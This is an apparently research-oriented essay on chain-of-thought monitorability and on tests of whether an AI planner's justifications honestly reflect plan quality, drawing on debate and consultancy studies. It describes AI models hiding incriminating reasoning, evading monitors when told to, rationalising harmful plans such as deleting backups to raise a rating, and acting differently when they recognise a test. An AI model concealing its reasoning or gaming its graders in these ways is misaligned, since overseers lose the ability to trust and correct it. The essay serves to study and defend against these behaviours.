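OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models of the time did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. The evidence changed in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

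OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. A developer could therefore see a planner's behaviour improve while its reasoning becomes less useful for checking that behaviour.

OpenAI's overview doesn't identify what caused the decline, so Astra isn't proof that penalties on reasoning cause concealment. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers another part of the debate, the model's use of looped Transformers. These pass information through the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen without words. Several safety experts were alarmed, though more about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra's own reasoning.

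At the end of the same month, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. They also advise tuning graders to penalise what the model does when it tries to exploit the test environment.

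### Telling a model not to mention the answer

A developer might try to get honest reasoning by telling the teacher model to leave out whatever gives a rationalisation away. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction of this kind. The teacher receives a question with a finished answer and works backwards, writing reasoning that leads to the answer. Another model is then trained on this reasoning.

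They compared a plain request, an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end, and a more forceful version of that instruction. The model could see the answer in all of these and in their own method, which starts with a neutral outline. The outline lists step types, such as planning, retrieval, inference and evaluation, each with a short description that leaves out results ("calculate the ratio", without the number). The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline.

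Their main measure, trajectory anchoring, captures how much the visible answer steers the writing. For reasoning R of T tokens, with question Q and answer A, it is

(1/T) Σₜ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

where H is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If four words are equally likely without the answer (2 bits) and only two of them with it (1 bit), the gap at that point is 1 bit. They also measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning, and how much easier the reasoning makes the answer to predict. The table gives the scores on their common scale, where lower means less dependence on the answer.

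| Instruction | Answer's words in the text | Steering by the answer | Answer predictable from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, more forceful | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Neutral outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer made the text look slightly more independent, but the answer influenced the writing more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who think of a white bear because they are trying not to, since a model has to track the answer in order to avoid it. That explanation is plausible, but these scores can't show whether it is correct. Two language models also judged 500 samples. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the suppressed reasoning as very slightly more dependent on the answer than the plain version, while GPT-5.4 rated it as slightly less dependent. Both rated the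 outlined reasoning as the least dependent of the three.

The choice of instruction also affected the models trained on the data. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.2 on a test of long conversations after training on the plain version, 35.5 and 33.0 after the two suppressed versions, and 39.4 after the outlined one. Training on any of the versions lowered the model's score on competition mathematics, which fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after the plain version and to 40.0 after the outlined one. An improved variant, which used a teacher trained to write such outlines, reached 44.2.

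This experiment concerns instructions and training data. The students learned by imitation and nobody penalised a rejected text, so it doesn't show that negative examples make a planner rationalise more. It also measured dependence on a visible answer, not whether the reasoning would sound as good for a wrong one. The experiment is still relevant to checks, because if a developer penalises mentions of the rating and the mentions disappear, the rating may still influence the plan as strongly as before.

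The outline may also help when a teacher writes the honest notes for *candour* pairs. The teacher already has the verdict on the plan, much as the model in the experiment had the answer. A developer could give it a fixed outline to fill in (what the plan saves, what the firm could lose, how likely that is) instead of a list of things it mustn't say. This is an extrapolation, and nobody seems to have tested it.

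### Whether to train on visible reasoning at all

The argument for not training on a model's reasoning is that the reasoning is useful evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning may contain information that training discourages in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave. This holds only if training doesn't also discourage it in the reasoning. Some researchers compare reasoning to held-out test data. After training a model to behave well, a developer needs evidence that the training didn't affect, to tell whether the model has improved or has learned to pass the checks. These researchers also worry that developers could gradually lose this evidence by training on reasoning to fix ordinary product faults, and not have it when a serious fault appears.

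Other researchers reply that all alignment training relies on imperfect signs of good behaviour, so developers always have to decide which signs to train on and which to save for testing. They think careful early training can shape the reasons a model acts on, and that a model with no settled bad habits yet has little to hide. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, a model first learns by imitating reasoning that applies written safety rules. A model trained only on its actions might learn the right action for a bad reason, and then act differently when the situation changes. These researchers would train against several strong and varied checks rather than simply penalise every suspicious thought.

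Redwood's reviewer takes a position between the two. The reviewer considers training on reasoning a risk but thinks it would be a mistake to focus on it too much, since spillover from outputs and imitation of earlier models' outputs could plausibly do more damage. A commenter on the review added that imitation itself could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether such training changes a model's reasons or only how it words them. Once developers have trained on the reasoning, they can no longer settle that question by reading it, so they have to test the model's behaviour in new situations or examine the network's internals. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning for disclosing an influence, which at least discourages concealment, but this too makes the reasoning somewhat less useful as an independent check.

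The case for early training offers little support for training on rejected drafts. Early training shows a model good reasons by example, whereas penalising drafts punishes a later model for stating bad ones. By then the planner has already formed the habit of favouring such plans, and the penalty may fall on the words that revealed the problem.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the penalty

This changes the earlier advice for planners that reason first, which was to let the contrast cover the reasoning as well as the plan. That advice was meant to stop the agent from arguing for one plan and proposing another, which is still a risk. But if people or monitors rely on the reasoning to catch bad plans, less candid reasoning is a worse problem, because they can at least see a mismatch between the reasoning and the plan.

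Reinforcement learning offers a way to avoid most of the conflict. Let the grader see only the plan and give it a reward R(z) of +1 or −1. The average push on a piece of reasoning r then depends only on the plans it leads to:

V(r) = Σ_z π(z | r, s) · R(z)

If the agent argues for deleting the backups, then proposes the deletion 80% of the time and something good the other 20%, V = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. Training makes the argument rarer even though no one graded it. If the agent leaves out the remark about its rating but still proposes the deletion 80% of the time, V stays at −0.6.

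Suppose the grader reads the reasoning and misses half of the deletions when the rating goes unmentioned. The silent version then earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = +0.2, and training favours concealment. The calculation assumes that the grader can recognise a bad plan from the plan alone. If it can't, hiding the reasoning from the grader removes one reason for the agent to conceal but doesn't make the labels right. The grader should also see the plan without its note, ideally as commands or the result of a test. Otherwise, the agent can still gain by writing a better note.

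With stored preference pairs, the developer can keep the reasoning as context and compute the loss only on the plan and any actions. This avoids training the wording of the reasoning, but the plan may stop matching it. Every few hundred steps, the developer can sample outputs and measure how often the planner argues for one plan and proposes another. If that share rises, it is better to switch to a grader that sees only the plan, or to have the planner write its plan first.

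The developer should also keep one judge out of training. It shouldn't label pairs, filter them or choose which version of the planner to keep, since picking the version it rates highest is also a way of training against it. Suppose the training judge rejected 20% of the planner's proposals before training and rejects 5% afterwards, while the unused judge still rejects 18%. Most of the apparent improvement then probably comes from better wording. The unused judge should come from a different model family and be given any available test results, so it is less likely to share the training judge's mistakes.

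## Testing whether justifications track the quality of plans

A developer can test for rationalisation by having the planner write about many good and bad plans and counting how often a judge approves each kind. Reading a single note can't show whether it is a rationalisation.

### The approval-gap test

The test needs 200 situations that played no part in training, each with one good plan and one bad plan. Something other than a reader's opinion must establish which is which, because the Planorama experiment found that readers' preferences barely predict which plan helps. It could be a simulated data loss or a fault that the developer inserted into a sound plan. The bad plans should look good, or the judge will reject them whatever the planner writes. The test then has four steps:

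1. Give the planner a situation and one of its two plans, and ask for an assessment.
2. Do the same with the other plan in a separate conversation, so that the planner can't compare them.
3. Show each plan and its assessment to a judge that had no part in training, and ask it to approve or reject the plan.
4. Subtract the approval rate for bad plans from the rate for good ones.

Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

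| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Approval gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 of 200 (80%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 10 points | ±8 |
| After training | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 points | ±9 |

With g and b for the two approval rates, the margin is

1.96 × √[g(1 − g)/200 + b(1 − b)/200]

The true gap before training was probably between 2 and 18 points, so the judge may have learned almost nothing from the assessments. The gap grew by 30 points, with a margin of error of about 12, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

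The formula treats the good and bad plans as independent sets, although they come in pairs. Accounting for the pairing usually narrows the margin. If the judge approved only the good plan in 30 situations and only the bad one in 10, the gap before training would still be 10 points, but its margin would be 6 points.

Developers should report both approval rates along with the gap between them. Rates of 80% and 70% give a gap of 10 points, and so do 12% and 2%, but approval is much stronger evidence of a good plan in the second case, where the judge is six times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) uses a measure based on a similar ratio. This measure, the agent score difference, is the logarithm of the judge's belief in an agent that argues for the truth, minus the logarithm of its belief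 in an agent that argues for a falsehood. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

They also explain why the judge's accuracy is a poor substitute. A judge that believes everything a mostly truthful model tells it will be right most of the time but provide no oversight. If 95% of a planner's proposals were good, a manager who approved all of them would be 95% accurate, but the approval gap would be zero.

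### What the assessment adds

The judge also sees the plans and may spot the bad ones without help, so a wide gap doesn't prove that the assessments are informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with a similar problem by running each test with and without the explanation. Here, the judge would first decide from the plans alone. If it approved 75% of the good plans and 45% of the bad ones, 30 of the 40 points would be there without the assessments, which would have added only 10.

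A narrow gap is also ambiguous, because the planner may be rationalising or may be unable to tell that the plan is bad. To find out, the developer can show the planner both plans side by side and ask only which is better. If it picks the good one in 180 of 200 situations but still recommends most of the bad plans, its assessments are omitting problems it can recognise. If it picks the good one in only 110, the developer has to improve its judgement before its notes can improve. A model's ability to compare plans can differ from its ability to write accurate assessments, as it did in the models that Cheah and colleagues trained.

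### Assessing a plan and arguing for it

The developer should run the test both by asking the planner to assess a plan and by asking it to argue for the plan. A planner responds correctly if it writes a strong case for deleting the backups when asked to argue for that plan, but it fails if it endorses the deletion when asked for an assessment.

After successful training, the judge might approve 80% of good plans and 40% of bad ones after reading the planner's assessments, but 85% of good plans and 80% of bad ones after reading its arguments for them. If the judge also approved 80% of bad plans after reading assessments, the planner would be arguing for plans when asked to assess them. Training could also leave the planner unable to argue for a bad plan. That isn't obviously an improvement, since a firm may want to hear the best case for an option before rejecting it.

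The arguments also help check the judge. If the gap is 40 points even when the planner argues as hard as it can for every plan, the judge is probably recognising the bad plans on its own, and the test needs bad plans that are harder to spot.

In ordinary use, the planner gets neither instruction and simply proposes a plan with a note. A model may criticize someone else's plan fairly and still defend the same plan as its own. Chua and colleagues got one of their weaker improvements when they made a wrong answer look like the model's own. The developer should therefore repeat the test with the plan inserted as the planner's own proposal, followed by the usual request for a note to the manager.

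### Setting the gap beside the plans

The test supplies the plans, so it can't show which plans the planner would choose. To find out, the developer has the planner propose its own plans in another set of situations and uses simulations or expert review to count the bad ones. Suppose 30% of its plans are bad before training. The table gives the share of approved plans that are bad if training improves the plans, the notes or both, assuming the notes on its own plans work as they did in the test.

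| | Notes unchanged (80% and 70% approved) | Notes improved (80% and 40% approved) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of plans bad | 27% | 18% |
| 10% of plans bad | 9% | 5% |

In this example, better plans help the manager more than better notes do. But when only the plans improve, the manager can still hardly tell from the notes which plans are bad.

If the justifications improve but the plans stay the same, the planner still proposes deleting the backups but now states what could go wrong. This helps if a person reads the justification in time to act on it, but not if the agent carries out its plans automatically. This result also suggests that training changed only the justifications, so the developer should look again at the pairs meant to change the plan.

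If neither the gap between approval rates for good and bad plans nor the number of bad plans changes, the training has failed. The worst result is a narrower gap with as many bad plans as before, because the planner has learned to write better rationalisations. A wider gap can also be misleading if the judge rejects all plans more often. If it approves 50% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, the gap is 40 points, but the manager loses half of the good plans.

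### Consultancy and debate

The closest published experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of how a person or a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. The manager with the note about backups is also in that position.

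Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the arguing models could read. The consultant had to argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. With a and b for the shares of right and wrong arguments that the judge accepted, accuracy was ½a + ½(1 − b). The approval gap a − b is therefore twice the accuracy minus one, which makes it possible to convert their results:

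| | Human judges: accuracy | Human judges: gap | Model judges: accuracy | Model judges: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 20 points | 48% | −4 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 56 points | 54% | 8 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76 points | 76% | 52 points |

People learned a good deal from one-sided arguments, even though half the arguments were for wrong answers. The main reason is probably that a tool marked which quotations really came from the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in tests with a model judge, accuracy fell. A note about backups would similarly be easier to judge if it linked each claim to a log that the manager could open.

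Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive by having each write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge became less accurate. In debate, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. A planner trained for approval is in the consultant's position, so the developer should expect the gap to shrink during such training and measure it again after each round.

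The overall approval rate would not show such a change. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training a consultant raised the share of cases it won from 36% to 50%, but these win rates don't show whether the extra wins were for right or wrong answers.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for an answer it chooses itself. This is closer to the situation of a planner, which normally chooses its own plan. Across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so the approval gap was about zero. In open debate, where a second model attacked the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right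 ones.

The result doesn't prove that the consultants were rationalising. They were told to argue, and a consultant that had chosen a wrong answer may have believed it. The wrong answers also probably came from harder questions. But a judge who hears only one side has no protection against a wrong answer, whether the consultant believes it or is rationalising. The models are from 2024, and later experiments suggest that how much an opponent helps depends heavily on the judge.

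*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared open consultancy with a setup in which a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. The experiments tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In three pairs, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

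The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critique. In one of the pairs without a benefit, the judge verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. It had begun to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Where the critic helped, one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing.

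A developer could therefore improve approvals with little effort by adding one independent critique. In the approval-gap test, though, the critique would hide what the planner's own text contributes, so it is better to report results both with and without it.

People and models may also respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both groups on scientific and technological discoveries, with 507 people and more than 40 experiments on models. Debate helped people but had mixed effects on models. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the second change could be chance (p = 0.068). A model judge is good enough for frequent checks during training, but some of the final judges should be people if people will read the notes.

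Human judges bring their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and consultancy tended to make them more confident whether they were right or wrong. Asking judges how confident they are, as well as whether they approve a plan, would show whether a planner's notes make managers more confident in bad decisions they would have made anyway.

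### Predicting what the planner would do next

Another family of tests checks whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour in related cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose the agent justifies deleting the backups by noting that nobody has restored one in eighteen months. A reader would predict that the agent would keep them if somebody had restored one last week. The developer changes that fact and runs the agent again. If it still proposes the deletion, the explanation misled the reader about what the plan depended on.

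Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

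(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

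Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points out of 30 to 36. The replacements therefore gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the model that wrote them had no access to how the first one reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the difference as evidence of some self-knowledge. For a developer, its small size is also a warning that a planner can score fairly well by giving the reasons most models would give.

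The questions in that study had two possible answers, whereas a plan can take countless forms. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes that a reader can predict that a summary will mention an event but not how the summary will be worded. The developer can ask the reader to predict one feature of the new plan, such as whether it deletes any backups.

Choosing which facts to change is harder, because the real cause may be something the note never mentions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such causes. Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and samples new responses to see which edits matter. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the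 parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, so investigating 200 surprising plans would cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of running the planner.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predicting model three tools for reading the target's activations, but none of them improved its predictions. For now, such tools don't look like a substitute for changing the situation and running the planner again.

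*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves. One objection is that models answer differently from run to run, so a single mismatch proves little. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation for Qwen3-32B and found that even a perfect predictor would have scored 78%, while the model's explanations scored 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A developer should still run each changed situation several times.

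Prediction tests are better at revealing that a planner is responding to something it left out of its note, but the approval gap is a better measure of whether the note helps somebody decide. An agent that openly deletes backups whenever this improves its rating is easy to predict, even though its plans are bad. A planner that honestly misjudges a risk may also pass the prediction test while misleading the manager.

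### Testing the tests on models with known faults

Before relying on a diagnostic, a developer should test it on a model with a known fault. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues did this in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (February 2026). They trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three puzzle tasks, with 5,000 examples for each. One copy learned to write its reasoning after receiving the answer, another to write it in code words, and another to write reasoning about an unrelated task instead.

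They had a separate measure for each fault. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning with the probability after a change. To detect reasoning written for a known answer, they removed the reasoning altogether. With p for the original probability and q for the probability without reasoning, the measure is

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, necessity is 0.91, which means the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. If both are 0.9, necessity is zero. The other measures detect code words by rewording the reasoning, or filler by replacing it with reasoning from another task.

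Each measure detected its intended fault during training, though not equally well at every stage. The signal from code words was clearest early in training and later weakened on one of the tasks. A developer who tested only the finished model could miss a fault that was visible earlier.

The test for rationalisation was easy because the prompt always contained the correct answer, so the model could copy it even when the researchers removed the reasoning. A planner that has settled on deleting the backups doesn't have that plan written in its prompt. All the answers in the training data were also correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the necessity measure can detect a persuasive case for a bad plan. The measure also doesn't apply to a note written after the plan, since removing later text can't change the plan's probability.

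The approval gap can be checked the same way. A copy of the planner that receives the verdict on each plan and reports it honestly should produce a wide gap, and a copy trained to praise every plan should produce almost none beyond what the judge can detect on its own. If the test can't distinguish these two copies, it won't detect the smaller changes that training on drafts is likely to cause.

### Two control runs

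A wider gap after training may not be due to the rejected drafts, because the planner also saw hundreds of good plans, practised the format and took many training steps. Liu and colleagues handled a similar problem by training a "healthy" copy on the same puzzles with unaltered reasoning. To isolate the effect of the rejected drafts, a developer needs to train two more planners from the same starting model, on the same situations and for the same number of steps.

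One control trains the planner to imitate only the final plans. If the main run uses *candour* pairs, this control should imitate the honest notes instead, because it has to keep the better half of each pair and leave out the worse half. The other control trains on the full pairs with shuffled labels, so which text counts as better is random. It uses all the same text as the main run, but its labels contain nothing useful that the planner could apply to new situations. Nobody seems to have published a shuffled-label run for this purpose.

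Suppose the four planners have these gaps:

| Planner | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Shuffled labels | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Final plans only | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Rejected drafts included | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Exposure to the texts had almost no effect. Good examples account for about 15 of the 30 points of improvement, and the drafts account for the rest. The margin of error on the drafts' share is about 12 points, so the evidence that they helped is much weaker than the overall rise from 10 to 40 suggests. Testing 800 situations instead of 200 would halve that margin. The developer should also train each version several times with different random seeds, because testing one planner on more situations doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

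If the shuffled-label planner had reached 35 points, the labels would hardly have mattered, and the planner might just have learned to write cautious prose that made the judge stricter about bad plans. If the planner trained only on final plans had reached 40, the developer could drop the penalty and avoid its risks. The developer also needs to compare the share of bad plans that each planner proposes, because the drafts might improve the plans without affecting the notes, or affect the notes without improving the plans.

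### What a wide gap can miss

The test works only for plans whose quality somebody can establish, and those are often the plans that least need a trustworthy justification. Nobody may be able to label a ten-year plan to reorganise a hospital as good or bad, for example. A judge may also be unable to follow an accurate warning about a plan that is too hard for it. The developer can use judges of different strengths and sort the situations by how well each judge does without the assessment. If the assessments help only where the judge was already doing well, the developer has little reason to expect them to help with harder plans.

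Another gap in coverage is bad plans of a kind that never appeared among the drafts. A planner trained on many rejected plans to delete data may become candid about deletion but still defend a plan to switch off security monitoring. To check for this, the developer can remove a category, such as security, from the training data and test the planner on it separately. A gap of 45 points on familiar categories and 12 on the removed one would mean that the planner had mostly learned which topics call for a warning. The developer can only run this test on categories that somebody has thought of.

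The planner may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Mayne and colleagues saw signs of this, though they describe it as rare. Two hundred tidy situations, each followed by a request for an assessment, would be easy to recognise, and a planner could assess its plans candidly there while still justifying bad ones in ordinary use. Using situations from real logs makes the test harder to spot. It also helps to collect notes from ordinary use and have engineers establish months later which plans were bad. If the gap is 40 points in the test and 15 in those records, the test situations may have been easier, but the developer should rely on the lower figure until that is clear.

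The gap is also an average, so it doesn't reflect how harmful each bad plan is. In the invented results, the judge still approves 80 of the 200 bad plans, and the gap is the same whether those plans would waste a few hundred dollars or destroy the customer database. Weighting each plan by the damage it could do would help, but 200 situations may include only a few disastrous plans. Even if there were ten and the judge rejected them all, its true approval rate for such plans could still be as high as 26%.
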